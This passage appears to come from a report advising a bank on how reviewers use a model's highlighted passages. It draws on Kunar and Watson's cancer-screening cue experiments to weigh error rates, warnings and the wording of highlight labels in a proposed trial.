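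Making half of the answers wrong would provide these judgements quickly, but people may behave differently when errors are rare. In Kunar and Watson's second experiment, where half of the images contained a cancer, a strong warning about the cues reduced both missed cancers and false alarms when the cues were wrong. In their third experiment, where only 10% of the images contained a cancer, the same warning reduced false alarms but not missed cancers. A second round with a realistic share of wrong answers would test whether the bank's results hold.

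### "Look here" and "this is why"

The bank could tell reviewers that a highlight means "look here" rather than "this is why the model answered yes". The first label is easier to justify because it doesn't claim that the answer depended on the passage. None of these studies compares the two labels, and no one appears to have tested whether the difference changes people's reliance.

Kunar and Watson's warnings provide the closest evidence, although they concern the cues' accuracy rather than their meaning. Telling people that the cues could cause them to miss a cancer made no difference. A stronger warning, which said that the cues were often incorrect and told people to ignore them, helped, but the cues still influenced them. The comparison group was told that the cues were accurate and asked to use them, so the gap between the groups may partly reflect that encouragement. *The message matters*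 (2024) varied how certain a cue's message sounded, which also differs from changing what the cue is supposed to explain.

If a mild warning has no effect, a new label may have little effect too. "Look here" doesn't imply that the model's answer is right, so reviewers might accept fewer wrong answers. But they may also take it to mean that the other passages matter less, which would make them more likely to miss a waiver there. The bank could test this in the same trial by giving half of each highlighted group one label and half the other.
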